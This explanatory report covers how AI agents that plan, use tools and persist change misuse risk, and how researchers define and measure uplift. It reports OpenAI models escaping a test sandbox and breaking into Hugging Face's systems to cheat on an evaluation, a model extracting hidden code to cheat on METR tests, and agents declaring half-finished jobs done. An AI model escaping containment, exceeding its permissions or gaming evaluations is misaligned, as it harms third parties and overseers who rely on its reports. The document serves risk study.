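# How AI agents that plan, use tools and persist change the risk of misuse

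## How does an agent differ from a chatbot for someone who wants to do harm?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The forms researchers study most include cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, surveillance and covert influence operations. Early worries about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, were that they might answer a user's question with dangerous information. A model that only answers questions is an answer engine, and its user carries out every action.

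Developers now also run the same models in a loop, as agents. An agent receives a goal, plans, acts on a computer through software tools, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hours. It can therefore do work that a chatbot leaves to the actor, meaning the person or group attempting harm. Uplift is the usual term for how much access to an AI system changes what an actor can do, or what it costs to do it, compared with the best tools available without that system.

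### The agent loop

As a harmless example of the loop, suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why her website has become slow and fix it. The model first writes a plan to read the server's logs, time the database and try a change. It then issues a tool call, a short structured request for the surrounding software to do something such as run a command or open a file. The software returns the result as text or a picture of the screen. The logs point to one slow database query, so the model drops the rest of its plan and works on the query. Its first fix breaks the checkout page, so it reads the error message, undoes the change and tries something else.

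The agent saves notes to a file as it works, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and a new session would otherwise start with no record of earlier work. On a larger job, it may give other agents their own instructions and collect their reports. The loop ends when the model judges that the goal has been met, the budget runs out, or the agent needs something from the owner.

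The software that makes all this possible is called the scaffold, or harness. It consists of the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and the machinery for starting other agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, separates three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how much text the model can take in at a time, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. A scaffold can get a model that takes in little text at a time through a long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may lose a detail that matters later. The survey reports that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does.

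An actor can get more out of a model without altering it by changing the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, tests a scaffold that splits the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and picks the next piece, an executor does that piece from a fresh start, and an auditor with read-only access checks what changed on the computer. Work is recorded as done only after the auditor confirms it. On WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that require work across several computer interfaces, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 51.8% with an ordinary coding scaffold and 80.7% with the new one. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder test of desktop work, its score rose only from 2.8% to 8.3%, so a better scaffold adds little when most of the tasks are beyond the model. Still, a test that uses a plain scaffold may miss gains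 as large as the one on WeaveBench.

### One intrusion, with each tool

A break-in to a computer network happens in a sequence of stages that security specialists call an attack chain. The table shows who does the work at each stage when the actor has an answer engine and when the actor has an agent. It assumes the model complies with the request.

| Stage | With an answer engine | With an agent |
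|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The actor decides, and can ask for background | The actor decides, and the agent gathers and sorts the background |
| Surveying the target's systems | The actor runs the survey and asks what the output means | The agent runs the survey, reads the output and records it |
| Finding a weakness | The model suggests possibilities, and the actor tests them | The agent tests possibilities and discards the ones that fail |
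| Gaining entry | The actor makes each attempt and reports each error back | The agent makes the attempt, reads the error and revises |
| Extending access | The actor has to understand an unfamiliar network well enough to ask the next question | The agent explores the network and picks the next step from its notes |
| Taking data | The actor searches, sorts and removes it | The agent searches and sorts, and the actor says what is worth having |
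| Profiting from it | The actor negotiates, sells or publishes | The agent can draft messages, and the actor still handles money and exposure |

A chatbot leaves much of the work to the person using it. Someone who wants to do harm has to know what to ask, judge whether the reply is right, run it, work out why it failed and choose what to do next. Each of these tasks takes some of the skill that the person hoped to do without. A novice with no training in the field is especially likely to get stuck on judging the reply, because a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one until somebody tries it. When an agent's attempt fails, the error message goes back to the model, which does the debugging.

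AI models have already done most of what the right-hand column describes, much of it on their own. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves higher privileges, moved from system to system, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

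### Misuse and agents that exceed their instructions

The Hugging Face break-in, however, was unauthorised agent behaviour rather than misuse. OpenAI had set its models a test, and nobody there meant them to attack another company to pass it. In misuse, a person wants the harm and directs the system towards it, whereas in unauthorised behaviour the agent takes a harmful route to something else the person wants. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly as its user says, and that not every disobedient model is dangerous.

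Agents disobey in small ways often enough to spoil measurements. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same scaffold (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

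Deliberate misuse and misbehavior by the agent itself call for different remedies and different evidence. Refusals, account monitoring and identity checks target people with bad intentions and do little about an agent that misbehaves for a well-meaning user. Containing the agent and limiting its permissions helps with misbehavior, but a malicious actor who runs his own scaffold sets the permissions himself. The Hugging Face case is good evidence of what agents can carry through, but much weaker evidence of what an outsider could get from a commercial product with its safeguards switched on.

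The problems can also occur together. A malicious actor's agent may stray from the chosen target or report a success that never happened, which could waste his money or expose him. An agent that ignores limits can therefore hinder a criminal as well as help him.

### What planning, tools and persistence each add

An agent's ability to plan mostly replaces skill. Someone who does not know what order the stages come in, or what to try when one fails, can leave both to the agent. Planning also replaces some coordination, because an agent that can divide a job can also hand out the parts, so the person has fewer helpers to recruit and brief.

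An agent that uses tools can do work that a chatbot's user would have to do by hand, which saves the user time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that GPT-4 could give step-by-step instructions for specialised protein-design software. Agents can now execute some of those design workflows themselves.

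Persistence saves the actor time, because nobody has to sit at the keyboard between steps. It also saves explaining the work again at every handover if the notes are good, but often they aren't. Righetti and colleagues ran a computing experiment with a coding agent and had to restart the machine, after which the agent had no memory of the first run. The researcher told it to keep notes across sessions. It then redid its earlier work but left out a correction it had already made, and she did not notice. Chen and colleagues list the same kinds of failure across the field, in which agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from the goal.

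The effect on cost is less clear-cut, because someone who uses an agent pays for computing instead of wages. The experiment just described cost about $760 over a weekend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own use of agents, puts the median researcher's daily usage in October at $2,400 at list prices, and the heaviest tenth at $23,000 or more. These researchers have an employer's budget and every reason to use it, so the figures are a poor guide to what a given crime would cost, but they do show that long-running agents can be expensive. Someone with little money may gain skill from an agent and still be unable to run it for long.

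### The argument from execution

The case for treating agents as a distinct misuse risk has three premises.

1. A harmful project is a long chain of work, and it fails if a necessary stage fails.
2. Carrying out the stages stops people more often than lacking information about them does.
3. Agents can carry out stages.

If this is right, a test of what a model knows can understate what someone could do with it. Two models might answer questions about network security equally well even though only one of them could carry out an attack on a network.

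The first premise fits an intrusion or a weapon well, but it fits some fraud badly, because writing a deceptive message is a short task and the harm comes from sending it to thousands of people. An agent may still help by running the operation at scale, but it does not need to follow one long plan to do so.

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from biology. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The two results fit the premise, because AI improved written instructions without a matching gain in finished work.

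However, the same pair of results casts doubt on the third premise, because the missing execution in that trial was bench work, which software cannot do. "Execution" covers at least two things, operations on a computer, which an agent can perform, and access to materials, premises, money and other people's trust, which it cannot create. CSIS pictures the actor as climbing a ladder towards the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. It can write propaganda and explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges or an audience that trusts the source. An established laboratory may have most of the physical rungs but too few programmers, in which case an agent adds a lot, and much more than it would for a novice with no laboratory.

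The argument is therefore strongest where every step can be done on a computer, and cyberattack comes closest to that. Elsewhere, a knowledge test can instead overstate the risk by counting good answers that the actor has no means of using. Even in biology, though, current tests do seem to miss some of what an agent could carry out. Righetti and colleagues observe that most leading companies test whether their models give out hazardous biological information or help users operate specialised biological software. The companies do not appear to study systematically whether an agent could modify or build such software.

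### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of how far the third premise holds on a computer is METR's time horizon. METR collects over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success based on how long the task takes a human expert. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which that probability is 50%.

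This number measures the difficulty of a task, though people often read it as the length of time an agent can run unattended. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so volume doesn't lengthen the horizon. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each task of that length. When METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

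The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The figures below for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 are from METR's chart, as given by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last figure is from the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

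| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart May 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

The estimates at the bottom of the table are much less certain than those at the top. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could set an upper limit. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The general trend is more certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

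The reasons for the rise may matter more for misuse than the exact figures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Someone using a chatbot has to recover from mistakes themselves.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), evaluates public models on work related to AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026),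 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because Faisal is relaying another press report, these two figures deserve less weight than METR's own tables.

For the update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, which it can't do for these tasks.

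Critics think the time horizon overstates agents' abilities even on technical work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar does not address reliability at all. This is a serious problem for an employer, but it matters less to an attacker who can try again. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. The chart puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 4 hours at 80% success. On real tasks at the same success rate, Naam finds horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the OpenAI figure after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

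OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Taken at face value, the October figures suggest that agents succeed about half the time on research tasks of around two hours, which is far less than a working week. Agents also did much better at some kinds of task than others, succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of those writing code to serve models.

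Neither set of numbers applies directly to a break-in. METR says its horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. That limitation probably matters less for a break-in, because an intruder is also new to the network. Agents do best when results are easy to check, and several stages of an intrusion come close to this, since an attempt at entry either works or fails. But METR's tasks are more clearly specified than an attack on a live network with people defending it. Deciding which victim will pay, or which of ten thousand stolen files are valuable, is closer to the kind of judgement on which models did poorly in the November tests. An actor who can make those judgements himself is likely to get more from an agent than one who cannot.

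## How should uplift be defined and measured?

Any measurement of uplift needs a baseline, which is what the same actor could do without the AI system. A model that writes a flawless plan for a harmful project provides no uplift to someone who could have found an equally good one online, but even a mediocre answer may help a lot if the person had nothing to start from.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, lists contradictory definitions of uplift. RAND, an American research organisation, has counted any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has used the term for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no person in the comparison. The word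 also implies an improvement, although a trial can find that AI made people worse at a task.

### A higher chance of success, or a lower cost

Let r be the list of an actor's resources: money, time, skill and people. Let p(r) be the chance that an actor with those resources succeeds at a particular harmful task. Write p₀(r) for that chance with the baseline tools and p₁(r) for the chance with the AI system. Uplift can then mean either of two things:

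- a gain in success, p₁(r) − p₀(r), for an actor whose resources stay the same
- a saving in resources, from r down to some smaller r′ at which p₁(r′) = p₀(r), for an actor whose chance of success stays the same

Unlike the gain in success, the saving in resources usually isn't a single number, because an actor can often trade one resource for another, for example by paying for an agent instead of recruiting a programmer. To express it as one, a researcher has to hold three of the resources fixed and measure how far the fourth can fall.

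The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Actor | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Time per attempt without AI | Time per attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 92% | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Novice | 2% | 40% | 100 hours | 100 hours |

Researchers who score only whether people complete the task will easily detect the novice's uplift but almost certainly miss the specialist's. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), they would need about 20 novices in each group, but about 3,200 specialists in each group to detect the rise from 90% to 92%.

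Yet the specialist may be more dangerous. In 100 hours he can now make ten attempts instead of one and expect about nine successes, if he has enough targets. The novice's expected successes in the same time rise from 0.02 to 0.4. About 22 such novices would add as many successes as one specialist, though there may well be more than 22 novices for every specialist. One measure that combines the two kinds of uplift is expected cost per success, the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding.

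Even a gain in success can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. The 4.7-fold improvement in non-experts' laboratory protocols, for example, was in the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 turns a 1% chance into about 4.5%, and a 50% chance into about 82%. Without the baseline rate, a reader can't tell how much the chance of success rose.

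### Measuring money, time, skill and people

Money is the easiest resource to count, since computing, equipment and materials all have prices. Trials usually hold it fixed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks for an imaginary attacker with $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. Nobody spent the money, so the study can't show whether it would have been enough. Real attackers also don't always pay list prices. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a criminal who ran attacks for about three weeks on a stolen key to an AI service.

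Researchers can measure how long participants take to complete a task, but some participants never finish. If the average includes only those who do, and AI helps weaker participants to finish, their slow times can make the AI group look slower than it is. Researchers can avoid this by keeping everyone in the analysis and recording those who ran out of time as having needed longer than the limit.

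Agents also make uplift harder to measure because a job can take much longer than the time a person spends on it. Someone might give an agent 20 minutes of attention over a ten-hour run. The ten hours matter to an attacker trying to exploit a weakness before the system's owner fixes it, while the 20 minutes may matter more to someone planning a crime around a day job.

Skill has no natural unit, so researchers usually use education or experience as a proxy, and their cut-offs differ. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. The nuclear part had no minimum. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted anyone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as a novice. Its participants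 ranged from philosophy and English graduates to people with science backgrounds who could program. The two studies therefore measured "novice uplift" in different populations.

Researchers can also compare novices with experts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and test scores don't capture some expert skills, such as noticing when an experiment has gone wrong without obvious signs. Trial results also depend on how well participants use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, gave participants four hours of training beforehand, but suggests that using the models well may take more expertise than that.

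Researchers rarely measure coordination. Most trials give a task to one person, and Gupta and colleagues' scenarios also centred on a single attacker or smuggler. RAND has tested small teams planning a biological attack with and without a model. Such a comparison can show whether a team does better with AI, but not whether a smaller team with AI would do as well as a larger one without it. To find that out, researchers would have to vary team size and look for the smallest team with AI that succeeds as often as the larger one. This is expensive because each team provides only one result.

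### The main definitions in use

Much of the current thinking about uplift builds on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) responded to a dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It defined marginal risk as the extra risk to society from these models compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. If a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is already on the internet, the answer alone is not evidence of marginal risk.

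Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat and the actors behind it.
2. Establish how much risk exists already.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. They judged that open models at the time added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable risk in faked sexual images of real people.

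Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it includes defences. An AI system might help a fraudster write many more deceptive emails, which is uplift, but if spam filters catch the new messages as well as the old ones, the risk to society hardly changes. Measuring p(r) against a real, defended target, rather than on an undefended exercise, would capture some of this effect.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) applies marginal risk to the stages of a cyberattack and grades each stage on a four-level scale: no demonstrated effect, demonstrated in research, demonstrated in real attacks, and large-scale use. The scale is useful for seeing where attackers and researchers have used AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI helped them. An attacker may use AI for a stage they could have completed just as easily without it.

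*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposed measuring the saving to attackers directly. The researchers chose a set of typical attacks based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. For each attack, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest to get through. At each stage, they considered the time, effort and knowledge required, and how hard it would be to repeat the attack on more targets.

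The emphasis on bottlenecks makes sense. Making a 5-hour stage of a 100-hour operation ten times faster saves only 4.5 hours, whereas the same improvement to an 80-hour stage saves 72. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four measures for each bottleneck: time to completion, success rate, a rough indicator of the knowledge still needed (such as how complicated the prompts must be), and how well the model can repeat the task across targets. They would then combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

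They tested only whether Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model running as a simple agent, could retrieve a hidden string in each of 50 new challenges. It solved 12 of them, 8 of the 10 easiest, 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model's makers concluded that it couldn't significantly assist a high-impact attack. That conclusion applies to an old model, and the method has a limitation that testing a newer model wouldn't fix. A solve rate measures what the model can do alone, not how many hours or how much money it would save a particular attacker. To estimate those savings, researchers need to know how much time and money that attacker would spend on the same stage of the attack without AI.

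Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for changes in speed, scale and depth. Speed roughly corresponds to time saved, and scale to the number of targets an actor can reach. Depth has no equally obvious measure, though more thorough access to a victim's systems would be an example. This definition suits a company that watches real attacks, and it can capture harms that a laboratory test would never include. However, Anthropic sees only what attackers did with AI, so it has to estimate what they would have done without it. The cases in its report are also the most notable ones its investigators found, so they aren't a fair sample of misuse.

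The six metrics that CSIS recommends are more of a checklist:

1. The harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it counts as achieved
2. The actor, and the resources that actor already has
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
4. The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
5. The human work and physical constraints that remain
6. Whether the same capability also helps defenders

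Most of this translates into p(r). Reliability is p, and expertise and speed are part of r. Concealment is harder to fit in. It raises p if an attacker would otherwise be caught partway through, but it also helps him after the attack by letting him avoid prison and try again. CSIS gives no formula for combining the six answers, so two evaluators could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

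Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, provide Threshold Exceedance Criteria that specify who counts as a non-expert, what an attack plan must cover and how much improvement is enough. The baseline is publicly available tools, which in their study meant the internet with a conventional search engine. The criteria also distinguish *generative uplift*, where the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from *revisionist uplift*, where it helps someone improve an existing plan.

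To measure generative and revisionist uplift, they divided 527 participants into three groups. One group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other things, without knowing which had involved the model. Either kind of uplift counts as material if at least one score rises by 10% or more of its scale and the rise is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons.

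By this rule, the model provided material uplift only for radiological weapons. Yet the experts judged its instructions to be of expert quality in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, which exceeded the study's 10% threshold for all four types. An evaluation based only on output quality would have flagged all four. This is good evidence that quality and uplift are different, although the experts were predicting whether plans would work, and nobody carried any out.

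The baseline for revision is weak because no group spent a second day revising without the model. The measured improvement therefore includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work. Requiring generative uplift as well protects against a false alarm from this source, but it also means the rule can miss a model that helps only people who already have a plan. In at least one field, generative and revisionist results moved significantly in opposite directions.

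The criteria also measure only gains in success, not time saved, and the eligibility rules exclude experts. The specialist in the invented example therefore couldn't take part, and his tenfold saving wouldn't count if he did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. That would reduce false alarms but make small trials more likely to miss real uplift, which may be the worse mistake in this field.

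### The baseline

Most trials compare people who use AI with people who use only the internet, but the internet now contains a good deal of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some developers limit the control group to "2023 level online resources". Search engines have since added AI answers, and AI has written many of the pages they find. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tests how well people can reproduce published research, one group works with a coding agent, and the other has to add a code to every Google search to turn off AI summaries.

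These precautions don't always work. Participants can use a chatbot secretly, and bonuses for good results give them a reason to. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of AI on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. If people in the control group get help from AI, the trial will probably underestimate the uplift.

Fewer and fewer people also use the internet without AI. It's still the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed an actor's abilities, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models already available. Suppose the novice in the invented example could reach 30% with an open-weight model that anyone can download. The new model would add 38 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but 10 compared with the open-weight model.

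Measuring uplift only against the previous model can hide a large cumulative increase. If the novice's chance of success rises from 2% to 40% over four releases, each release might add 9.5 points. With a 10-point threshold, developers could approve all four without recording material uplift. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it eventually makes every new model look dangerous, including one that adds nothing to its predecessors. Reporting both comparisons avoids both mistakes.

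### The actor, the endpoint, the time limit and the safeguards

Testing a different type of actor can reverse a result. A model that explains the basics may help novices but not experts, while one that automates a tedious expert task may help only experts. CSIS therefore recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. But most trials use people who are easy to recruit. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get their 527 participants, and Zhang and colleagues relied on ten people, who worked alternately with and without AI, for the multiple-choice and written parts of their study. Experts in weapons or offensive hacking are far scarcer, which is one reason to expect less evidence about the actors who would gain most from saving time.

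The choice of endpoint, the result that a trial counts as success, can affect the findings as much as the model does. The 153-person laboratory trial found that AI had no significant effect on the main endpoint, completing a sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group finished that this is weak evidence either way. On one task, growing cells, participants with AI needed less time and fewer attempts. If the main endpoint had been time on that task, the main finding would have been that AI helped.

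*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along a procedure instead of relying on one final result. This shows where AI helps and where people still get stuck. Each added measure also raises the chance of a false positive, so researchers should name the main endpoint in advance and correct for the number of others. An improvement at an early stage may not help an attacker who can't get past a later one.

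A trial's time limit can make time saved by AI show up as a higher success rate. The invented specialist takes 100 hours without AI and 10 with it. If a trial allows 200 hours, AI raises his success rate by only two points. If it allows 20 hours, he will almost always fail without AI and usually succeed with it, so the same model appears to provide about 90 points of uplift. Both results are valid because r includes time, but each should be reported with its time limit. The limit should match the time the actor would have, which may be months for a patient criminal. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest tasks, which is generous for a trial but short for a harmful project.

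Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures the product that most people can use, while one with refusals and filters switched off measures what the model could provide to someone who gets around them or obtains a version without them. The difference may be smaller than a developer hopes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used commercial models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. But the difference may also be large. After Amazon trained its model on the types of request that had produced uplift and updated its content filters, Gupta and colleagues repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

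### When the agent does most of the work

All these trials measure the combined performance of a person and the AI they use as an assistant. This can understate what the AI can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices assisted by the same kinds of models. The novices apparently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them, so someone who handed the task to the model would often have done better.

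People normally hand tasks over to an agent, so *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares agents directly with the people in an earlier RAND trial of cyberattack skills. Such tests are also much easier to repeat than human trials. A researcher can run an agent hundreds of times under identical conditions, while human participants differ in ability and can attempt a challenge for the first time only once.

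The definition of p(r) still works in this case. An agent's success rate when working alone estimates p for an actor who contributes a goal and enough money for computing, but almost no skill, very little attention and no helpers. But the baseline must still be a person. An agent that completes 60% of a set of attacks gives a large uplift to a novice who would complete none of them, but may not raise the success rate of a specialist who already completes 90%.

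When researchers test an agent working alone, they have usually chosen the target, confirmed that the task is possible and defined exactly what counts as success, all of which a real attacker would have to do. In the operations that Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. An agent-only test can therefore overstate what a novice who can't make those decisions would achieve, while a trial of assisted novices can understate what someone would achieve by delegating to an agent.

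Researchers could measure the human contribution by varying it. The same agent could attempt a task with no human help, with a novice who may intervene up to five times, and with a specialist who may intervene at any time. If the success rate hardly changes, the agent has replaced most of the skill the task requires. If it rises sharply with the specialist, skill still matters, and researchers could use the record of interventions to see where. CSIS asks evaluators to report the human work that remains, which they could quantify by counting interventions and minutes of attention per success.

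## Why can an unreliable agent still be useful to an attacker?

The main argument against agents as tools for long attacks is that errors compound. If an attack takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent succeeds at each with probability q, its chance of completing the attack is qⁿ. One of the simulated network attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as a test has 32 steps. An agent with an 80% success rate per step would have a 0.8³², or about 0.08%, chance of completing it, which is roughly one in 1,260.

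Agents do fail in this way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that agents that can do the parts of a task do not reliably complete the whole. In one test, GPT-4 planned trips of several days that had to meet many requirements at once. Only 0.6% of its finished plans succeeded, though it met individual requirements far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and the best combination of reasoning models with separate software to check and criticise their plans reached about 65%. The formula qⁿ does not account for such checking, because it treats the first mistake as the end of the attempt.

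### Recovering from a failed step

Now suppose the agent notices when a step fails and can try it up to three times. It gets stuck only if all three tries fail, so its chance of getting through a step is 1 − (1 − q)³. If the agent is no more skilled than before, q is still 80%, so that chance is 99.2%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.992³², or about 77%.

If each step has an 80% chance of success, an agent that starts over after every failure needs about 6,300 attempts at individual steps, on average, to complete 32 steps in a row. An agent that repeats only the failed step needs an average of 40 (32 ÷ 0.8). Persistence therefore matters a lot to an attacker, and an agent that loses its notes partway through may lose most of its advantage.

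The 77% figure assumes that failures are independent, that the agent notices every one, and that it can undo the damage. The table relaxes these assumptions but keeps the average first-try success rate at 80%.

| Assumption | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| The agent never retries | 0.08% |
| It tries up to three times and notices every failure | 77% |
| It tries up to three times but notices only 90% of failures | 38% |
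| It tries up to three times but notices only half of failures | 2% |
| It notices every failure, but each step has a 5% chance of being beyond its ability | 17% |

If an agent misses one in ten of its failures, its chance of success therefore halves. Some failures in an intrusion are obvious, such as a rejected login, but others are harder to notice. For example, an agent may copy thousands of worthless files and record the job as done. A failure can also be irreversible, such as when the agent crashes the system it is trying to enter.

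The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. Albayaydh and colleagues describe coding agents that repeat commands that have already failed and reread files they have already processed. On web tasks, success rates of 40% to 50% can fall below 10% when the same task follows a long history of earlier interactions. A failed attempt adds to that history, so the third try may be less likely to succeed than the first.

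METR's data also suggest that retrying helps less than an agent's average success rate implies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The most likely explanation is that some tasks are well within an agent's ability and others are well beyond it. If so, one failure suggests that the task is beyond the agent and that another attempt will probably fail too.

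### What one success costs

When a whole attempt fails, the actor can often start again. If each attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the actor will need 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. At $5 an attempt, even the agent that completes only 0.08% of attacks would cost about $6,300 per success, which may be too much for a novice but not for an established criminal group.

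Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, wants evaluators to report the cost per success alongside success rates. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from its own cyber challenges. In one, a leading model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, and each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In the other, it had to move between systems and exploit a known weakness. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, and each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965 on average. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both tasks as practically solved, though someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the model could hardly do either.

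If an agent has never succeeded at a task, however, paying for more attempts may not help. Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent before giving up. Failure after $10,000 of attempts is much better evidence of a limit in the agent's ability than failure after $2.

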